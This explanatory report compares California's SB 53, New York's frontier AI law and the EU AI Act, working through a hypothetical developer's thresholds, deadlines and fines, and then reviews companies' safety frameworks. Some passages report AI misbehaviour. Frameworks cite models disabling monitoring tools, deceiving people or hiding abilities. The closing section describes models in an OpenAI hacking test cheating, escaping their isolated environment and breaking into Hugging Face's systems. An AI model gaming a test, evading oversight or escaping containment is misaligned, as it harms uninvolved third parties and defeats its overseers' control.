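All three texts were final by the end of March 2026, and a developer could work out what each would require of it. Alder, a hypothetical company, has engineers in San Francisco and New York and customers in Europe. It is planning a general-purpose model that needs 9 × 10^25 training operations: 6 × 10^25 for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

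Alder's model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so Alder would have to meet every duty in Article 55 to offer the model in the EU. But it is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, so neither state would treat it as a frontier model. If Alder has never begun training a model above that threshold, it is not a frontier developer either, and it could release this one in California without a safety framework or a transparency report, even if it had $20 billion in revenue.

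### What counts towards the total

Both state laws count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining towards the threshold. If they counted only pretraining, Alder could add as much reinforcement learning as it liked and never reach the threshold. This matters because a model may become more capable with little change in its pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text before any later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of this loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little.

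The state laws also count training that a developer adds later. Suppose Alder releases its model at 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning for an update. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model and needs a transparency report by the day of its release. Alder becomes a frontier developer earlier, when it starts the extra training intending to pass 10^26.

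Compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to classify. Many developers use an older model to write training material for a new one, and a recital of the AI Act expressly includes that compute in the EU's total. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention generating data. If Alder had used 2 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic data before training, it could argue that its total for California was still 9 × 10^25, and the Attorney General could argue that it was 1.1 × 10^26.

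A company that adapts somebody else's model is usually not covered by the state laws, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine advises that companies that only license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the result as its developer if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original.

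### Exemptions, and the Commission's power to designate

In the EU, passing 10^25 creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut. Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold. It can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. That would be hard to argue for a model that writes software and carries out long tasks alone, and the Commission can reject the argument.

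The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, among other things. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If Alder trained an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still impose the full duties. Alder could ask for a reassessment after six months.

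Neither state gives an official the power to change which developers are covered. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators removed this power and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. New York's DFS can make rules, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so a company could challenge a rule that changed it.

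The AI Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. SB 53 has no exemption for open models, universities or charities. A private university with a hospital could easily have more than $500 million in revenue and would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model. Training one would be far beyond most universities' budgets, however.

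SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or that federal law preempts it. If a defence contract barred Alder from describing a model's safeguards, Alder could leave out that description but would still owe the rest of the report.

### Twice the compute, and revenue around $500 million

Suppose Alder doubles both stages of training, to 1.2 × 10^26 operations of pretraining and 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.8 × 10^26 puts the model above all three thresholds, so Alder's revenue starts to matter.

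| Training compute | Revenue in the previous calendar year | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | Any amount | No duties, if Alder has begun no larger model | Full duties |
| 1.8 × 10^26 | $490 million | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Full duties |
| 1.8 × 10^26 | $510 million | The same, plus a framework, risk summaries at release and internal-use summaries; in New York, also a disclosure statement and a fee | Full duties |

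The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If Alder earned $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it would remain a smaller developer until 1 January 2028, and could train and release frontier models throughout 2027 without publishing a framework. AI companies can grow this fast, so the delay could matter.

The test counts gross revenue from any business, including affiliates' revenue. A laboratory with $20 million in sales is therefore a large developer if a company with $50 billion in revenue controls it. The test excludes the revenue of a minority investor without control.

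Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis. At $100 million, both versions of Alder in the table would have had to publish a framework. The higher threshold spares a growing company some expense, but a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

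### Where the developer and its customers are

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If Alder kept its model off the EU market, it would avoid Article 55, but its duties in California would not change.

Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as covering developers that make their models available in the state. The disclosure statement is also required for developing a model "in whole or in part" in New York, so Alder's New York engineers could trigger that duty during training, before the model had any customers.

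SB 53 has no clause on territory. It defines a frontier developer by what the developer trained, without mentioning where the company or its customers are located. This hardly matters for Alder, whose office is in San Francisco. But a developer in Paris or Hangzhou that sold access to Californians could argue that the statute was never meant to govern training abroad, and the text does little to settle the question.

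### Efficient training and the states' threshold

Alder's smaller model would not be unusual. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's post, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance benchmarks. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, quotes the post as adding that many used "considerably less". It also relays a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the states' broad way of counting would not bring these models above the threshold.

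SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not one, however capable it is. Internal-use summaries and mandatory incident reports also cover only frontier models. In the text that AGORA reproduces, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with other models. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also depends on the threshold, because the law defines catastrophic risk as risk from a frontier model.

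Anthropic, or any company like it, may still be covered by the law. A developer is covered once it starts training a single model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, and it stays covered even if its later models are smaller. If it has enough revenue, it must also publish a framework and follow it. The wording of that framework affects the company's legal exposure. If the company promises to test every model it releases, the Attorney General could argue that skipping the tests on a small one breaks the promise.

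The whistleblower rules also cover models below the threshold. They define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general, so the law protects a safety employee at a frontier developer who reports a danger from a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations. If Alder had never begun a larger model, it would not be a frontier developer, and its employees would not have this protection.

"Most" means that some Claude models may be above 10^26 operations. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that these probably included Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5. He had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but lowered the estimate after Kaplan's post. Nobody in the thread could name the covered models with confidence. This is hard even for an informed outsider, because SB 53 does not require a company to publish a model's training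 compute.

More efficient methods would widen the gap. Nesov estimated that techniques from 2026 let developers reach the same capability with about a third of the computing power. If that is right, Alder could match its larger model with 6 × 10^25 operations and owe neither state a report on it. Developers may instead use the spare computing power to train better models, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next large training run to go well beyond 10^26. The largest developers would then stay covered, while a growing share of the models they sell fell below the states' threshold. The EU is less exposed to this, because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

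When Newsom signed SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press counted five covered companies. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local reported this as a comment on the threshold for reporting an incident, which is separate from the test for computing power, so the remark is poor evidence about coverage. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

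### New definitions due by 1 January 2027

In case its threshold becomes outdated, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 figure will stand until legislators pass another bill. Under the earlier version of the bill, the Attorney General could have changed the scope by regulation.

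The department must consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules, the views of interested parties, whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple, and Alder can tell in advance whether it will be covered because it has to budget for a training run before starting it. But outsiders can't easily verify the answer. If some of the best models now fall below the threshold, it also falls short of the law's broader aim of covering frontier models.

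The California Department of Technology said it would review only input submitted before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's post. Its staff can still consider the post, because the statute requires them to assess recent evidence. But other companies, researchers and critics cannot use the department's form to respond to the post before the first report. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives no end date for the report, so their next opportunity should come in the review for January 2028.

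The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to 10^25, which would match the EU's and cover both versions of Alder's model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed that figure on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported him as saying that the figure was about 100 times below the compute of leading frontier models, and that the costs would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. Kaplan's post four days later weakened the claim about compute, because if most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The revenue test partly answers the concern about costs in California and New York, where a smaller developer would owe only the basic duties.

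Legislators could also define a frontier model by what it can do. For a related purpose, pacing AI development, Anthropic proposes combining tests of a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and its contribution to building new AI systems. Such measures are more closely related than compute to the dangers that SB 53 addresses. But Alder could not know before training whether its model would qualify, and somebody would have to run the tests. A compute threshold combined with a power to designate models below it, as in the EU, would still give developers most of the advance notice and let regulators cover a capable model trained with less compute.

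Advisers to the governor have recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If legislators adopted the recommendation, the compute threshold would matter less, though they might still need one to decide which companies owe the heavier duties. Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks.

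### A calendar for the larger model

Suppose Alder had $600 million in revenue in 2026, has signed the EU code and has never trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. It begins training the larger model on Monday 1 February 2027, partly in New York, and releases it in California, New York and the EU on Tuesday 1 June. If Alder used all the time available, its calendar would look like this.

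| Date | What is due | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February 2027 | Disclosure statement and payment to DFS | New York |
| 1 February | Framework on Alder's website | California, New York |
| 15 February | Notice to the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations | EU |
| 15 March | Alder's internal approval of its framework | EU |
| 22 March | Unredacted framework to the AI Office | EU |
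| 1 May | First summary of any internal-use assessment, then one every three months | California, New York |
| Early May | Start of external evaluation, to allow 20 business days | EU |
| 1 June | Transparency report on Alder's website | California, New York |
| 1 June | Model Report to the AI Office | EU |
| 22 June | Full Model Report, if Alder qualified for the extension and sent an interim report | EU |
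| 1 December | Six-monthly update of the Model Report, unless an exception applies | EU |
| 1 February 2028 | Yearly review of the state framework | California, New York |
| 1 June 2028 | Yearly assessment of the EU framework | EU |

Under SB 53's definitions, Alder becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it begins training. The law gives it no grace period, so on a literal reading Alder must publish its state framework that day. Researchers could then read Alder's general promises four months before the release, but they would see the findings about this model only on 1 June.

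The AI Office would receive the framework about ten weeks before the release instead of one week, because Alder knew at the start of training that the model's training compute would pass 10^25 floating-point operations.

The date for the first internal-use summary is less certain. SB 53 sets a three-month interval but no starting point, and the date in the table assumes the count begins when training starts. Alder could argue that it has no frontier model to summarise until its training compute passes 10^26 operations, about 83% of the way through pretraining. If it reached that point in April, it might not send the first summary until July, after the release.

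#### An incident in August

Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday 9 August 2027, Alder's engineers establish that the company lost control of the model in a hospital and that the model caused a patient's death. This is a critical safety incident in California and New York and a serious incident in the EU.

| Deadline | Who must hear from Alder |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 August, 9:00 | The police or another suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (California and New York) |
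| Thursday 12 August, 9:00 | DFS |
| Thursday 19 August | AI Office |
| Tuesday 24 August | Cal OES |

If the incident also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, Alder would have to report it to the AI Office by 11 August. Alder could save work by writing one report for the earliest deadline and sending it to all the authorities. If Alder first reported to the AI Office on 19 August, the EU code would require an update by 16 September. If Alder then resolved the incident on 30 September, the final report would be due by 29 November.

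If both states let Alder follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own, New York would still require a copy of each federal report, Davis Wright Tremaine notes. California's law lets Cal OES accept a federal rule even if it doesn't require Alder to send the state anything.

### The largest possible fines

Section 22757.15 of California's code sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. A smaller frontier developer faces no penalty under this section, even if it ignores its duties.

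New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Hochul's December 2025 announcement gave the $1 million as an upper limit, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" that amount, which could suggest a minimum. DFS can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for violations involving its disclosure statement, or $365,000 for a full year.

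The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Suppose Alder publishes its transparency report late, misleads readers about its testing, misses an incident deadline, and makes comparable mistakes in the EU.

| Maximum fine | Revenue of $600 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
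| California, one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| California, three violations | $3 million | $3 million |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York, three violations | $7 million | $7 million |
| EU | $18 million, or €15 million if a euro costs more than $1.20 | $600 million |

With $20 billion in revenue, Alder would earn California's maximum penalty for one violation in about 26 minutes and the EU's maximum in 11 days. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to match the EU's $600 million, and New York would have to prove 201. For the smaller company, with $600 million in revenue, 18 violations in California or seven in New York would match the EU maximum of $18 million.

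The number of violations could therefore matter more than the amount of each fine. SB 53 does not specify whether a framework that is missing for 30 days counts as one violation or 30, and the Attorney General might argue that each day, or each model, is a separate violation. A company would argue that one missing document is one violation. The EU's ceiling depends on turnover, so the Commission has less need to count violations separately, although it must keep the fine proportionate.

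The contrast is greatest for a developer just below the states' revenue threshold. With $490 million in revenue, Alder would face no fine under section 22757.15, but the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, the higher of that amount and 3% of its turnover ($14.7 million). The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost a company with one main product far more than the fine.

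#### Who may sue

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. In New York, the Attorney General brings the main penalty cases, while DFS handles the daily charge. In the EU, the Commission investigates and fines developers itself, and a developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. A company that builds products on Alder's model can complain to the AI Office but cannot impose or collect a fine.

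None of the three regimes lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking its disclosure duties. Someone injured by Alder's model would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. California's unfair competition law is another possible route, because people can sue under it if they lost money through an unlawful business practice, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. A court would have to decide whether a missing safety report had caused the loss.

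If Alder punished a protected employee in California for reporting a violation, the employee could sue the company directly and ask for an early court order to stop the retaliation. If the employee showed that the report had contributed to the punishment, Alder would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

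## What developers published in the first year

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. The framework describes how the company evaluates and reduces risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures.

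Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. OpenAI released a new Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

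Companies could start from a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had put into the public domain. It contains sample wording drawn mainly from the EU code and blank sections for a company to fill in.

### A legal framework beside a voluntary one

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep an older, voluntary policy separate from their legal framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of the ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office.

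A company has good reason to keep a voluntary policy, because it can try out a strict or experimental commitment there without risking a fine if the commitment proves unworkable. OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to a dangerous model that needed relatively little computing power.

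The disadvantage is that the company chooses which promises California's Attorney General can easily enforce. Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute urged it to restore earlier commitments to pause that the new version had weakened. SB 53 requires developers to publicly justify material changes to the legal framework. If the earlier commitments appeared only in the voluntary policy, the law did not require Anthropic to explain why it weakened them.

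The voluntary policy may also be the more informative of the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the other document because the researchers found it more comprehensive.

A company that advertises a voluntary policy and ignores it could still face a lawsuit, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", a statement the Attorney General could cite against the company.

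OpenAI's use of one document for two jurisdictions might extend its duties in California. The document covers frontier models under SB 53 and models with systemic risk under the AI Act, for which the compute threshold is ten times lower. California would not require a transparency report on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. But if OpenAI skipped the promised risk assessment for that model, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI had broken its California framework. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had made this promise only for the EU.

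### Where companies set their thresholds

OpenAI sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

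OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from its models with the help available from 2021 tools. This fixed baseline is a strength, because a company that compared each new model with those already on the market could use a rival's dangerous release to justify relaxing its own standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

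To decide whether a model has reached a new tier, OpenAI first runs tests that approximate the danger, and it sets the relevant scores in advance. Low scores on some tests can rule out the tier, but high scores don't prove that the model has reached it, so staff also consider evidence such as expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations before making what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The company says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but an outsider would find it very hard to prove that a holistic judgment had broken the framework.

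OpenAI describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the EU code requires measurable tiers for it as one of four compulsory risks. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. Its document is only a public summary of its EU framework, so the missing tiers do not prove a breach. But OpenAI also writes that it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess this risk, which suggests that the full version may not be much more developed.

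*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes and then works out what could cause them. One such outcome is a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta describes how such an attack could unfold, for example to extort a ransom, and gives examples of the abilities that would make it possible. Readers can compare those abilities with the tests Meta later reports. This comparison is harder when thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", as they do in many companies' frameworks, according to the paper.

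xAI became less specific. The same study notes that its draft framework contained definite capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to xAI's decisions about release. SB 53 would let the company describe a weak procedure, but its framework has to say something about safeguards that respond to test results.

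Google DeepMind's April revision of its Frontier Safety Framework tightened security against theft of its models. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the new standard for models with misuse risks adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. The analysis calls the revision an improvement overall, but says the new governance section is thin and the framework relies on internal judgment.

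Thresholds have little effect if nobody has the authority to act on them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

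### Internal use and updates

OpenAI's legal framework covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. This would include a coding model that learned to disable the company's monitoring tools, but apparently not an employee's use of an unreleased model to plan a biological attack. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they approach catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and gives evading oversight only as an example.

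Cal OES may therefore receive few summaries from OpenAI, since companies only have to summarise the assessments they make. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before staff start using a model widely, instead of afterwards. It credited Google DeepMind with adding internal use to its framework.

Google DeepMind has revised its framework more often than SB 53's yearly review would require. It published the first version in May 2024 and announced the third in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Version 3.1 followed seven months later. OpenAI says it will update its legal framework as model capabilities, evaluations and regulations develop, which leaves the timing largely to the company.

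SaferAI's researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. They argued that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them. The justifications that SB 53 requires should help, at least for the legal frameworks.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. The allegation concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because the company had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework.

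Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card released with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

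This reply led to two disagreements, one about wording and one about evidence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. On evidence, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project doubted that the company could show that its new model lacked this ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

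The system card seems to have met SB 53's main requirements for a release document. OpenAI published it on time, with the model, and included its test results and its view of how the framework applied. That did not settle whether OpenAI had followed the framework. If the system card's explanation only clarified the framework, OpenAI did not need to do anything more, but if it materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days under SB 53 to publish the modified version with a justification. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not obviously help OpenAI, because it covers statements and the main accusation was that safeguards were missing.

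The Midas Project's better argument was that OpenAI should have clarified the ambiguous wording in its framework before the release. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time. Instead, it interpreted its own promise in a document published at launch, when the stricter reading would have been most inconvenient. The case on autonomy is harder to judge from outside, because a benchmark of software tasks does not necessarily measure whether a model can operate independently for long periods.

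A spokesperson for the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or settlement over the release is publicly known.

A similar complaint would now be harder to bring. The older text made a specific promise that the Midas Project could check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises "appropriate" safeguards suited to a model's abilities and how the company releases it, and its description of the tiers does not attach particular safeguards to each one. OpenAI may have had other reasons for drafting the legal document more generally, but the change reduces the company's exposure.

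*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. SB 53 was not yet in force. If a large developer released a new frontier model without a model card in 2026, the Attorney General could show a violation without having to interpret any of the company's promises.

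### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI's study, dated December 2025, is the most detailed assessment of what companies had promised by the time SB 53 took effect. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The researchers published all 780 scores with quotations and reasons for each, so readers can check them.

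The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. This weakens the defence that the standard is unattainable, because developers had already made the commitments needed to reach that score.

Every company scored 10% or less on committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

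These scores measure what a company promises and how firmly it does so. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a company keeps its promises or has set its thresholds well. A careful company that writes little could score below a careless one that writes a lot. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this, but it is still a reason for caution about G42's ranking.

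The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The table gives SaferAI's scores beside the index's grades for safety frameworks alone. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

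| Company | SaferAI score, December 2025 | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

SB 53 took effect between the two editions of the index, and no company's grade for its framework changed by more than one step. Two rose, two fell and one stayed the same. Changes this small could easily reflect a new panel member or a different view of the same text. They are no evidence that the law had greatly improved the frameworks by June, although it was early to judge.

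In the separate area of risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+. The experts grade against an absolute standard. Because the companies' models had become much more capable, testing that seemed adequate for an earlier model might no longer have satisfied the experts.

The two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks. The panel also has a tie to politics through one of its members, Sneha Revanur, who is the president of Encode. A company's grade for information sharing depends partly on its policy positions, including whether it endorsed a call for a temporary ban on superintelligence. The grades for frameworks and risk assessment are therefore more useful here than the overall grades.

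A company can score higher than most on documentation and still get a failing grade for safety. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built an automated system that scores the documentation of 50 models. It checks for 23 kinds of information, with safety evaluations and critical risks making up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most other providers scored below 60%. xAI's score reflects whether it has relevant documentation, whereas the institute's experts considered what the company does about risk.

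The documents are hard to compare because their section names vary so much. The same study found 947 different section names across the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the platform Hugging Face. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them. SB 53 does not prescribe headings or a format.

### Retreat from promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement in place.

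Companies scaled back their commitments as the frameworks were becoming enforceable, possibly because a broken promise could now lead to a fine. Competition explains the change at least as well, and some of the companies referred to competitors.

### How far companies used outsiders

There is little public evidence about outside evaluators. In the July index, OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a diverse set of outside testers. Three of the six risk assessment indicators concern outside checks: independent review of a company's safety evaluations, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The experts gave one grade for all six, so readers cannot tell from OpenAI's C+ how long any tester had or whether any tested a version without safeguards.

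The institute sent companies a questionnaire about each evaluator's financial ties to the developer, any role in its governance, and whether the evaluator depended on the developer for business. California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a requirement to disclose whether outside assessors were independent, so the institute, a charity, was asking companies to volunteer some of what the bill would have made compulsory. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

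Companies' frameworks leave them considerable discretion over outside checks. OpenAI lists third-party evaluations among the extra evidence it considers when a model may have reached a new tier, and takes recommendations from external experts "as available and appropriate" when justifying the remaining risk. The institute credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. It told Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit, and Meta to set up a way to audit its framework.

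### What remains out of sight

All these assessments rely mainly on what companies choose to publish or tell researchers. Outsiders cannot read the Model Reports held by the AI Office or the internal-use summaries held by Cal OES. They also cannot check whether a company had a sound reason for redacting a California document.

The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last, partly because the French company had published no full safety framework. Mistral has signed the EU code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should hold an unredacted framework that the graders never saw. The low grade is a fair judgment of what Mistral tells the public, but it is weak evidence of the quality of any confidential document.

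The security of model weights is especially hard to assess. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on it, so the institute did not grade that spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on securing weights.

More detailed frameworks would let outsiders check more of what companies do without seeing confidential files. Ziosi and colleagues treat the right level of detail and the choice of which companies to cover as open questions. They also describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which overstates the statute because Cal OES can demand little. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI because the Preparedness Framework tied specific safeguards to a specific level of risk.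 California does not require companies to be that specific, though New York's "in detail" wording may.

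## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test of incident reporting

Six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The models looked for ways to cheat on the test. Without being told to, they escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

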